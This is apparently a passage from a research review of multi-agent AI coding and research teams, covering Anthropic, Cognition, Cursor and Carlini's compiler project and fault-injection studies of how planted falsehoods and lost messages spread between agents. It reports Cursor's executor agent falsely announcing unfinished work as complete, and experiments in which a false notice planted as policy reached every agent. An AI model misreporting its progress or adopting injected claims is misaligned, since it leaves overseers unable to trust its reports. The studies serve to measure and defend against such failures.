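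At the time of the report, the orchestrator waited for every worker in a batch to finish. It couldn't redirect workers while they ran, the workers couldn't coordinate with one another, and one slow worker could delay the whole batch. If four workers finish in two minutes and the fifth takes ten, the batch takes ten minutes, and the four fast workers are idle for 32 of the 50 worker-minutes. If each worker has a 5% chance of being this slow, a batch of five has a 1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23% chance of delay, and a batch of ten has a 40% chance. Even with these delays, Anthropic says that running workers in parallel, and the searches within each worker in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

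If the orchestrator continued without a slow worker, the team would spend less time waiting, but Anthropic expected that it would then be harder to combine results, keep the team's information consistent and stop errors from spreading. Waiting lets the orchestrator plan the next batch from a known set of findings.

Anthropic's engineers addressed two other weaknesses of tightly coupled teams. They made the software save checkpoints, so that an agent could resume after a crash instead of losing hours of work. They also had subagents save some results to files and pass only a reference to the orchestrator, which avoids losing information through repeated summarizing. Neither measure helps with a flaw that all the workers share. Human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose pages written to rank high in search engines over better sources such as academic papers. More workers would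 only have brought in more of these pages, so Anthropic had to add advice on source quality to the prompts.

### Cognition's case for one continuous thread

Walden Yan (2025), co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argues in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* that dividing a job among parallel agents usually makes the result fragile. His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One agent is assigned the moving background and another the bird. The first draws a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The agent that combines the parts must then reconcile these two misunderstandings.

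Yan's first principle is that agents should share their full histories, not just individual messages. He argues that sending both workers the original request is not enough, because it is often only a small part of what they need. In real use, the orchestrator may have talked with the user for several turns and read various files before dividing the work, and any of those details could change how a worker should understand its part.

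Full histories still don't solve the problem if the workers run at the same time. Both workers may know that they are copying Flappy Bird, but neither can see what the other is drawing, so the bird and the background may have different visual styles. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions give bad results. A programmer who creates a bird has also decided on its size, its colors and how fast it falls, even if nobody asked.

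The difficulty grows quickly with the number of such decisions. Suppose two parts of a program must agree on ten unstated choices, and two agents working separately make the same choice 90% of the time. The chance that they agree on all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the orchestrator settles five of the ten in its instructions, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. (These numbers are only illustrative, and real choices are not independent.) To guarantee agreement this way, the orchestrator would have to foresee and settle every choice, which would mean doing much of the work itself.

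Yan prefers a single agent that does everything in order and can see its earlier actions at each step. For jobs whose history is too long for the agent, he suggests a second model that compresses the history into the important details, events and decisions. He admits that this is hard to get right, and Cognition trained a smaller model specially for it. A single agent avoids conflicts between workers, but on these long jobs it depends on the compressing model. If that model leaves out a decision, the agent may later contradict that decision, and no other agent has the full history needed to notice.

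Yan did approve of how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used subagents in June 2025. The main agent could start a subagent to answer a question about the code, but the subagent usually wrote no code, and the main agent did not work in parallel with it. Yan also thought that agents would eventually be able to settle their differences by talking, as human engineers do, but that current ones could not do so reliably. In a session that September, recounted in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), he still compared splitting a task among agents to a game of telephone.

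He gives one practical example of a bad handoff. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous descriptions and made the wrong edit. By 2025, developers more often had a single model decide on the edit and make it. The rest of his argument is based on reasoning and Cognition's experience, and he gives no measurements of how often parallel agents fail.

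### What Cognition has said since

In March 2026, Cognition announced in *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins* that a main Devin session can divide a task, assign the pieces to other Devins, follow their progress, resolve conflicts and combine the results. Each worker has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the others, and can test its changes before reporting back. The user can open any worker's session to inspect its work or send it a message, and so doesn't have to rely on the main session's account.

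A month later, Yan (2026) revised his advice in *Multi-Agents*. He now thinks several agents can help if only one of them writes and the others contribute information or judgment. For example, a second agent can review the writer's code. In another arrangement, which Cognition calls a "smart friend", a cheap model does the work and consults a more capable one when it gets stuck.

The smart friend worked less well than Cognition had hoped with its own small model, SWE-1.5, because SWE-1.5 was poor at recognizing when it needed help and what to ask. The smart friend also tended to speculate about files SWE-1.5 had never opened, instead of telling it to read them. Yan reports better results when both models were strong, as when Claude and GPT models consulted each other, but he gives no figures.

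Yan's rule of a single writer fits the manager Devin somewhat awkwardly, because its workers do change code and he expects such teams to take on features that need ten separate sets of changes. The likely way to reconcile the two is that each worker is the only writer in its own copy of the code and the manager decides how the copies fit together. The conflicts Yan described in 2025 could still occur, but they would show up when the manager combines the work. Yan acknowledges that managers gave overly detailed orders about code they had little information about, and wrongly acted as if their workers could see what they saw. He also acknowledges that, by default, workers did not pass on discoveries that other workers needed.

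He remains doubtful about large groups of agents that negotiate with one another freely, and calls them "mostly a distraction".

### Cursor's shared file and its locks

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, tried something close to what Yan had advised against. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin (January 2026), describes experiments in which hundreds of agents worked on one program. In the largest, the agents wrote a web browser of over a million lines in about a week.

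His first design had no orchestrator. The agents had equal status and shared a file that listed who was doing what. An agent would read the file, choose a task and write down its choice. To stop two agents from choosing the same task, the software used a lock, which allows only one agent at a time to change the file. A lock couples the agents very tightly, because an agent that doesn't release it stops all the others.

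Locking often failed. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and others crashed while holding it. Some tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without one. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting, and twenty of them did only as much work as two or three would have. Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* puts the figure at one to three.

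A formula for computer performance that Gunther published in 1998 helps explain such losses. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies it to agents. With N workers, the amount of work done relative to one worker is

C(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1)).

Here σ is the share of the work that only one worker can do at a time, such as changing a locked file, and κ is the cost of keeping each pair of workers consistent. If κ is zero, twenty workers do the work of two or three when σ is between about 0.30 and 0.47, which means each of Cursor's agents would have needed the lock for about a third to a half of its work. At those values, even an unlimited number of agents could do only 1/σ times the work of one, or roughly two to three times as much.

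A positive κ reduces the team's output further, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the team's size. If σ is 0.05 and κ is 0.01, ten workers do the work of 4.3, and twenty do the work of 3.5. Lin's figures don't show how much of the loss came from waiting and how much from other confusion, so we can't use them to determine σ or κ.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. Agents no longer waited for a lock, but they still chose small, safe tasks and left the difficult ones, perhaps because a large change was more likely to conflict with another agent's. The team stayed busy for long periods without making much progress.

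### Planners, workers and the gates between them

Lin's next designs gave agents different roles. In the first, a planner wrote a plan, an executor made sure workers carried it out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each cycle took as long as its slowest worker, as in Anthropic's research system. The plan also couldn't change during a cycle, so agents that had started in the wrong direction kept going until the next cycle.

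To make the team more flexible, Cursor dropped the planner and the judge and let the executor plan continuously. The executor now had to explore the code, plan, start workers, check on them, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was finished. It began stopping at random, doing the workers' jobs itself, and announcing that the project was complete when it was not. Lin concluded that the executor had too many roles at once. An orchestrator that does everything can evidently fail without crashing, and in this design no other agent had the authority to replace it.

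The final design arranges planners in a tree. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand a part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Workers take single tasks, work in their own copies of the code and don't communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends a report to the planner that requested the task, covering what it did, any concerns and any departures from the plan. In an interview with the programmer Simon Willison, Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, around 300 on each machine.

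Cursor also removed an agent called the integrator, which had controlled quality and merged everyone's changes. With hundreds of workers, the integrator had become an obvious bottleneck, and Lin decided that workers could resolve conflicts themselves. This removed a single point of failure for the team's progress, but it also meant that no single agent looked at all the work before it entered the program.

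A strict rule about errors caused a similar bottleneck. When Cursor required the code to be correct before every commit (a saved set of changes), a single typo could stop the whole team. Many agents rushed to fix the same mistake and undid one another's repairs, while others fixed things unrelated to their tasks. Cursor then relaxed the rule and accepted a small number of errors, expecting that some agent would soon fix them. In Perrow's terms, this added slack. The team reached about 1,000 commits per hour, but the shared code was rarely free of errors, and Lin suggests that an agent should regularly take a copy and repair it before release. He says the error rate stayed small and constant but gives no number.

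Mistakes in the original instructions were harder to contain. An early version of the browser had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, and Lin blames the specification he and his colleagues wrote. Agents also used outside code libraries for parts they should have written themselves, until later instructions listed the forbidden libraries. Every planner and worker acts on the instructions given to the root planner, so when those instructions are wrong, adding workers only produces the wrong software faster.

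Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use, and Lin later wrote that it "fell far short of polished software".

### Sixteen agents and the same bug

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Nicholas Carlini in February 2026, describes a team of agents at Anthropic with no orchestrator. Carlini had 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, which translates source code written in C into instructions that a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could compile Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, although it relied on an existing compiler, GCC, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs.

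These agents also used locks, with much less trouble than Cursor's. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that tracks changes to code, made the second choose another. The important difference is probably that each lock covered only one task, so an agent that forgot to release a lock blocked only that task. In Cursor's first design, a single lock covered the whole list, and any agent that held it blocked everyone. Agents with different tasks could still edit the same code, and Carlini says such conflicts were frequent but the agents could resolve them.

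The agents worked smoothly while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each could take a different one. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling it is effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini used GCC to divide the problem. A new test compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, which he knew to be reliable, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If it didn't, the agent could compile more of the files with GCC until it found the one causing the failure.

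This helps because agents that test different samples of files tend to find different bugs. Suppose the agents' compiler mishandles 20 of the kernel's files. A test that uses it for every file always fails, and every agent hits the same first error. If the test uses it for a random 5% of the files instead, the chance that the sample contains none of the 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the chance that it contains exactly one is about 38%. The method misses bugs that appear only when the agents' compiler handles two particular files together, and Carlini needed another technique to find such pairs.

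Without an orchestrator, the team depended heavily on its tests. Carlini says the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped agents from committing such changes. A bad test would mislead all 16 agents at once, which makes the test suite a single point of failure even though no agent is in charge. Carlini, who used to test the security of companies' products, also worries that people will see the tests pass and assume the work is finished.

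The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most test suites, but the code it produced ran slower than code from GCC with all optimizations turned off. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarizes an outside review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools. Lattner was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review is that design and long-term care of the code matter more once AI automates writing it.

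### How far the task explains the disagreement

Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less in 2025 than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic warned that teams were a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and gave most coding tasks as an example. Cognition's Yan did not object to subagents that look things up. He later pointed out that both companies had found that teams worked first for agents that only read. Agents can destroy each other's work if they edit the same function, whereas reading the same web page twice wastes some tokens.

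The same contrast appears in the number of tokens used to share documents. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) considers a team that sends every agent the full text of a shared document at every step. With five agents, 50 steps and a plan of 8,192 tokens, this takes 5 × 50 × 8,192 ≈ 2 million tokens, mostly to repeat text that hasn't changed. If agents keep their copies until someone edits the document, token use falls by a factor of at least S/(n + W), where S is the number of steps, n the number of agents and W the number of edits. Five edits would give a factor of 50/(5 + 5) = 5, and 20 edits a factor of only 2. Parakhin's simulations showed larger reductions, between 84% and 95% depending on how often agents made edits, but he ran them without language models. His method also allows only one agent at a time to change a document, which is close to Yan's rule of a single writer.

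The coding teams of 2026 show that the division between searching and coding is too crude. Hundreds of agents edited one program, and most of their code was usable for the experiment's purpose. But their progress depended on how well someone had separated the work. Carlini's agents worked well in parallel on independent tests, got stuck on the kernel, and worked in parallel again once he found a way to split that task. The kernel had not changed, so how easily a task can be split depends partly on the tools around it.

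Cursor's next experiment gives the best evidence on this point. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compared the team from the browser project with a redesigned one. Both teams had the same models and the same amount of time to write a version of the database program SQLite in the language Rust, using only SQLite's 835-page manual. Lin graded the results with a large set of database queries that the agents did not know about, and tried four combinations of models for the planners and workers.

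| Measure | Old team | Redesigned team |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered correctly by the four-hour limit (range over model combinations) | 11% to 77% | 73% to 85% |
| Conflicting edits, with Grok 4.5 | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file, with Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages, with Grok 4.5 | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of engine code, with Fable 5 planning and Composer 2.5 working | 64,305 | 9,908 |

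With Grok 4.5, the old team made about 68,000 commits before Cursor stopped it, and averaged more than one conflict per commit. Its planners also duplicated each other's work and created three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. These are the conflicting decisions that Yan had warned about, on a much larger scale.

The redesign addressed them fairly directly. Planners now make the design decisions themselves, and they must not assign the same question to two parts of the tree. They record decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision references the document. If two planners unknowingly contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents. A neutral agent also resolves conflicting edits, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or abandon their own. When a file becomes so large that many agents collide in it, the software blocks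 further changes until an agent has split it up.

Both teams had the same task, so the task cannot explain the difference between them. Better models alone were not enough either. Although Fortune (2026) reported Cursor's view that models had become smarter and could stay coherent for much longer than in earlier swarm experiments, Cursor also ran the old team on models released after the browser project, and with one of them the team still produced tens of thousands of conflicts. Strong models did partly compensate, since with Fable 5 as planner the old team eventually passed the whole test too, using over six times as much code.

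In this experiment, Cursor changed many parts of the team at once, including the version-control software, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. It also tested its own product on one task, and one of the models, Composer, is its own, as *Cursor Agent Swarms* notes. Luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference in conflicts, but the scores are less certain because agents chose different strategies and progressed at different rates.

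Yan objects that the browser and the C compiler both had a simple measure of success that anyone could check, which most real software lacks. *Cursor Agent Swarms* makes a similar point about SQLite, which has unusually thorough tests. But the SQLite agents could not use those tests while they worked, so the tests cannot have coordinated them. They did have a manual that specified in advance what each part of the database should do. This left fewer decisions on which they could differ, though they could still disagree about how to organize the code.

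A translation from one programming language to another leaves even fewer decisions open, because the old program already defines how the new one should behave. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a project at Anthropic, which owns Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Anthropic says Sumner used Claude Code to produce a million lines in less than two weeks. That speed is weak evidence of how quickly agents could build a product whose users are still deciding what they want.

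None of the coding reports shows that a team did better than one agent would have. Lin's SQLite experiment compared one team with another. He also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without a second model, mainly to measure the cost. He graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality.

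## Experiments that plant errors in agent teams

The errors that Cursor and Anthropic reported arose on their own, so nobody could say exactly where each one began or what the team would have produced without it. Fault injection avoids this problem by planting known errors. A researcher runs a team on a task, runs it again with one message changed or removed, and compares the results. This measures the spread of errors directly, which Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4 do not. Engineers have used fault injection to test processors and computer networks for decades, because many serious faults are too rare to wait for.

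Fault injection shows what happens after an error, but not how often errors occur. If a planted error ruins 80% of tasks, but agents make that kind of error in 1% of tasks, such errors will ruin about 0.8% of all tasks. The results also depend heavily on which error the researcher plants and where.

### How a false statement becomes the team's view

Suppose the five workers on the bicycle report share one conversation. The market-size worker reads an old web page and incorrectly writes that the national statistics office no longer publishes bicycle sales, so the team should use a survey of retailers. The forecasting worker has no reason to doubt this and no instruction to check it, so it bases its forecast on the survey.

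The forecasting worker then restates the claim without citing the web page, telling the others that its numbers come from "the retailers' survey, now the only national source". The pricing worker now has two messages that make the same claim, and the regulation worker soon has three. Each new message looks like confirmation, although they all go back to one outdated page. The sections already agree when the orchestrator compares them.

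Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe this process mathematically. They count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without the claim. By this definition, the forecasting worker has adopted the claim about the statistics office even if its section never mentions the office. Let β be the chance that one message containing the claim leads an agent to adopt it. If m colleagues are repeating the claim, the agent adopts it in the next round with probability

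1 − (1 − β)^m.

For a fully connected team of five agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37, which means that one agent has a 37% chance of passing on the claim. Repetition raises that chance in this model even though it adds no evidence. Three agents have a 75% chance of passing on the claim, and four have an 84% chance.

The model also has a recovery rate δ, the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. In the best-fitting versions, δ never exceeded 0.025, so agents almost never dropped a claim they had adopted. However, Xie and colleagues made these estimates by giving agents a meaningless codeword and checking whether it appeared in later messages. The estimates therefore reflect how readily agents copy text more than how readily they believe it.

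Later corrections also have more contaminated work to undo. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a correction at the second step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, one at the fourth step after 2.9, and one at the sixth after 3.9. They interpret this as growing resistance to correction, but the result doesn't show whether the agents would accept a late correction.

### Where the error enters

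In an early comparison of team structures, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues (2024) made agents faulty on purpose and measured how much performance fell. It fell only 5.5% in a hierarchical structure, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other. Of the other two structures, a one-way chain and a group of equals, the better lost 10.5% and the worse lost 23.7%. They also tried two repairs: letting every agent challenge the messages it receives, and adding an inspector that reviews and corrects messages. At best, these recovered 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors.

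Later experiments are less encouraging about hierarchies. Xie and colleagues tested six widely used software frameworks for agent teams. In the instructions of the agent that starts the work, they planted a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Each team had three or four agents, with roles such as product manager, engineer and reviewer. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had.

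The notice moved through one-way chains one step at a time. In teams where all the agents read the same conversation, it reached everyone within three steps. Every team included a reviewer, but the reviewers did not reliably stop the notice. They read the output of the other agents, who by then treated the notice as true.

In the two frameworks with an orchestrator, Xie and colleagues also varied where they planted the notice. When they gave it to the orchestrator, the infection rate was 100% in both. When they gave it to a worker, the rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A worker's error has to get past the orchestrator before it can reach anyone else, but the orchestrator's own error goes straight to every worker. (One agent is already a quarter of a team of four. If these rates are shares of agents, as in the main test, then in many runs even the worker with the notice did not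 act on it, perhaps because the orchestrator never called on that worker.)

The main weakness of this experiment is that the notice was part of an agent's standing instructions, which developers want agents to follow. When Xie and colleagues sent a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final output. The main exception was MetaGPT, a framework modeled on a software company, where the claim affected the output in 46.7% of runs on math problems. When the same kind of claim was worded as company policy, it affected the output in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. So the agents did not believe everything they read, but they did respond to signs of authority, which an orchestrator's messages carry by design.

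Xie and colleagues do not appear to state which language model the agents ran on, so it is hard to tell whether a current model would be as compliant.

### When later agents remove errors

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found mostly the opposite in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. The agents wrote about ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and blockchain. Each agent saw the original request and all earlier answers, then wrote a new version. The researchers' design includes planted errors, but they don't report separate results for those runs. Their main results track false claims that the models made on their own.

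Software split each answer into claims and scored them from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 in chains of two agents and from 0.422 to 0.272 in chains of three. Jamshidi and colleagues also matched the claims in each answer with those in the next to track what happened to them.

| What the next agent did | Share of claims tracked |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
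| Kept a false claim | 21.3% |
| Weakened a false claim | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Damaged or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the meaning of a claim | 1.6% |

Agents thus corrected or weakened claims far more often than they made them worse, but part of the improvement came from saying less. In the three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. A system that looked up documents before answering was more accurate (0.815), but its claims were less well supported on average (0.352).

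The order of the models seems to explain only part of the fall in scores. In Jamshidi and colleagues' figures, each model's average matches the average for one position in the chain, so it seems that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. Scores may therefore have fallen partly because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims. A smaller test varied the order. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last, so reading earlier answers did help. But chains that ended with Llama scored 0.26 or 0.27, so the choice of final model had almost as large an effect.

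The scoring method can miss small errors because it relies partly on how closely a claim resembles a reference fact, and a sentence with one wrong date can closely resemble the correct sentence. The rest of the score comes from a language model that judges each claim and may catch some of these errors.

The difference between the two studies probably comes largely from what the agents could know. A model has learned about photosynthesis from many sources, so it can often recognize another model's mistake about it, but it can't know from its training that a notice about one project's data source is out of date. The agents' jobs also differed. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents each produced a new version of the same answer, while most of Xie and colleagues' agents had to build on what they received. A workplace team is often closer to Xie and colleagues' teams, since its tasks depend on prices,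 file locations and customer requests that its agents learn only from one another.

### Lost messages and false content

An agent can also receive too little information. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) on 100 tasks involving a shopping site, a site's administration pages, an online forum, software repairs and office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers' software intercepted a message between agents, then removed it, delayed it past a deadline, cut out part of it, altered its content or replaced it with an old one.

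Zhou and colleagues compared three teams. In the sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision. The hierarchical team has a supervisor that assigns the work, checks the evidence and makes the final decision. The team they call flat is the same as the sequential team, except that the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.

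A fault reached its intended point in 15,882 runs. It affected later work in 89.4% of these runs, and 80.2% of them failed. Both figures depend strongly on the team's design. After a fault, the flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential team in 3.3% and the hierarchical team in 3.2%. The 80.2% is roughly the average of the three teams' failure rates, so a study with more flat teams would have reported a much lower figure.

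The choice of faults also favored the flat team. Five of the six main fault conditions affected the final handover of evidence, and the flat team's extra link bypassed that handover by design, delivering a clean copy of the evidence. When the handover message was lost, the extra link raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points compared with the sequential team, turning 584 failed runs into successes and causing no new failures. When the fault occurred earlier, before the worker had its evidence, the extra link changed the success rate by less than one point, because both links depended on the same missing information.

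On some tasks, Zhou and colleagues counted a run as a failure if the evidence delivered to the team did not support the answer, even if the answer was right. In one forum task, the team answered correctly, but the run failed because the fault had removed three required pieces of evidence and the verifier had accepted the message anyway. Some runs would also have failed without any fault. Among tasks that the teams had solved in the matching clean run, faults made the flat team fail 37% to 62% of the time, depending on the model, and made the other two fail about 97% of the time.

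The faults also reached the agents more reliably than ordinary network trouble would. In a separate test of 3,600 runs, Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network itself, for example by delaying data or dropping connections, and recorded no effect on the messages the agents received in 36.0% of the runs.

Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical team did poorly, while Huang and colleagues found hierarchy the most resilient structure, probably mainly because agents in the two hierarchies had different routes for communicating. Huang and colleagues let the lower agents talk to each other. Zhou and colleagues' supervisor had one worker and one route by which evidence could return, so losing one message cut the supervisor off from the evidence completely.

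Lost messages are easy to notice. Among 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% showed no immediate sign of trouble, but this share was zero when the final evidence was missing or late. It was 26.3% when the evidence was altered and 76.2% when part of it was missing. Agents usually stop or report an error when they receive nothing, but they usually carry on when they receive a readable message with a gap in it.

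A second path therefore improves a team's success rate much more than it improves oversight. In the runs where Zhou and colleagues could compare the teams, adding the path cut the failure rate from 94.6% to 32.1%. Silent failures, which give no immediate warning, fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. They made up about half of all failures after the change, compared with fewer than a fifth before.

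A team can also recover from a lost message by checking the website again. In 110 runs on the administration pages, the fault removed an observation on its way back from the website. In 82 of these runs, the worker later received another table from the site, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. The chance to check again is slack in Perrow's sense, and it existed only because the worker was still browsing. Once the worker had finished and handed over its evidence, none of these teams went back to the site.

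The harm from each type of fault varied with the task. In the flat team, altered content ruined 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software repairs. Missing content ruined 53.0% of shopping runs. It ruined every software repair, because those tasks required explicit evidence for the decision. Switching to another model rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the flat team's extra link rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. However, the three models do not cover a wide range, and none was the strongest available at the time.

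### Two kinds of repair

Zhou and colleagues tested separate repairs for lost messages and false content. The software resent lost messages and discarded duplicates so that the team would not carry out the same action twice. To protect against false content, it compared the evidence with what the task required and fetched the information again if something was missing or inconsistent. Of 106 failures, resending and removing duplicates fixed 72 and checking the evidence fixed the other 34, with no overlap.

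This fits how each repair works. Sending a false message twice only repeats the error, and a content check can't examine a message that never arrives.

Fetching information again works only if the new copy does not have the same fault. In one test, Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence in 18 runs of the sequential team. With both repairs in place, the team recovered in all 18 if the corruption affected only the first delivery, and in none if it also affected the replacement. The flat team could still use its extra link when the replacement was corrupted, but it too failed every time when both links were corrupted, a small example of a common-cause failure.

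A team can also reach a correct result despite internal errors. In another test, the flat team completed every run despite the faults, but in 97.2% of runs at least one agent had accepted incorrect evidence. Someone who looked only at the results would have thought all the checks were working.

Zhou and colleagues' check had the unusual advantage of information about what evidence a message should contain. Xie and colleagues built a more general check, a program that reads every message between agents before delivering it. The program splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from confirmed ones, and returns the message to the sender for correction if a claim contradicts them. When it can neither confirm nor reject a claim, it attaches a warning or looks for evidence, depending on the setting.

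Without the program, the team's final output avoided the planted falsehood in about 2% of runs in one comparison. With it, the average was 89% in the setting that used the fewest tokens and 94% in the strictest. Those settings used about 21,000 and 58,000 tokens per usable result, respectively. When each agent instead reviewed its own message before sending it, the rate was 32%, probably because rereading a message gives the agent no new information about whether it is true.

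Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the program to see which ones it needed. When it could detect false claims but not block them, the success rate fell to 3.1%, almost as low as with no program. This is close to a direct test of a failed checker. The team kept working and used more computation than an unprotected team, but had almost no protection. Because every message passes through the program, it is also a new single point of failure for this kind of oversight.

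The program's results may be better than a typical company could expect, because Xie and colleagues built a knowledge base for it to check claims against. To check a claim about last week's sales, a company would need a trustworthy record of those sales that the agents cannot alter. Without one, many claims would go through with only a warning attached.

### When more links help and when they spread errors

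The extra link in Zhou and colleagues' flat team kept many runs from failing, but links between agents also carried the false notice in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) model both effects in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, asking whether a network can have enough links for agents to correct one another but too few for an error to keep multiplying.

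Their first condition concerns accuracy. Each agent has its own answer, which is right with probability p, and sees the answers of the agents it is linked to. It adopts the majority answer, counting its own, and breaks ties at random. If p is 0.8, an agent with no links is right 80% of the time. One link does not help, because the two answers either agree or tie. Two links raise the accuracy to about 90%, a third adds nothing, and four raise it to about 94%. An accuracy target therefore sets a minimum number of links per agent, which Niu and colleagues call k*.

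The second condition concerns spread. Let q be the chance that an agent adopts an error it is exposed to, and let τ measure how much exposure one link provides while the sender still holds the error. If every link provides the same exposure, an error multiplies at each step by roughly

R = q × τ × λ.

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair. λ measures how fast the number of possible routes through the network grows with each step. An error tends to die out if R is below 1 and to grow if R is above 1.

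The conditions conflict because λ is always at least the average number of links per agent, which is at least the minimum. In a network that meets the accuracy target, λ is therefore at least k*, so R is at least q × τ × k*. If this product is 1 or more, no network meets both conditions. If it is below 1, a connected network in which every agent has exactly k* links meets both and has the lowest possible R, provided such a network exists.

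In Niu and colleagues' example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and the target is 90%, which requires at least 16 links per agent. With τ at 0.12, no network works once q exceeds about 0.52. If q is one third, networks with 16 links per agent work, but networks with λ of 25 or more do not.

The following table applies their formulas to five agents, with p at 0.8 and q × τ at 0.3. Niu and colleagues did not test a star pattern, in which four workers communicate only with an orchestrator.

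| Pattern | Links in total | λ | R | Accuracy of the least connected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Ring | 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 90% |
| Fully connected | 10 | 4 | 1.2 | 94% |

If every agent must be right at least 85% of the time, the ring meets both conditions. The star fails on accuracy because its outer agents have only one link each, and the fully connected team fails on spread because its R is above 1. If the target is 93%, every agent needs four links. Only the fully connected team has that many, so no arrangement of five agents meets both conditions.

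The star passes the test for spread because an error has to keep returning to the center to spread further. An error at a worker can spread over only one link and produces 0.3 new cases on average, while an error at the center can spread over four and produces 1.2. The expected number of new cases is therefore multiplied by 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36 every two steps, or 0.6 per step on average, so the error eventually dies out.

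If the error starts at the center, all four workers receive it immediately. On average 1.2 of them adopt it, as many as in the first step of the fully connected team. The workers also have no links to one another, so they cannot check the error among themselves. R describes whether an error keeps growing over many steps, so it does not limit the damage from the first step. In practice the damage may be greater, because workers are likely to trust an orchestrator more than a colleague. In Xie and colleagues' tests, an error planted in the orchestrator had an infection rate of 100%.

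The same gap is clearer in one-way chains. Xie and colleagues use a similar threshold, in which an error grows if β × λ is greater than δ. A one-way chain has no loops, so its λ is 0 and the formula predicts no growth, however easily agents accept errors. Yet in their chain of five agents, 92% ended up repeating the codeword. The error could spread without multiplying because agents passed it from one to the next.

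The conflict between accuracy and spread also depends on how agents communicate. Niu and colleagues show that if each sender divides a fixed amount of attention among its recipients, the number of links does not change R. But software can copy a message to ten agents as easily as to one without weakening it, so equal exposure on every link seems more realistic for teams that share a conversation. A fixed amount of attention would better describe agents that can hold only a few separate exchanges in each round.

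Niu and colleagues' simulations suggest that R is only a rough guide to the risk of large outbreaks, which were less common when R was below 1 but still occurred. With 32 agents and q at one third, at least seven agents adopted the error in 4.6% of runs when each agent had 16 links (R = 0.64), and in 19.6% of runs when each had 30 (R = 1.2).

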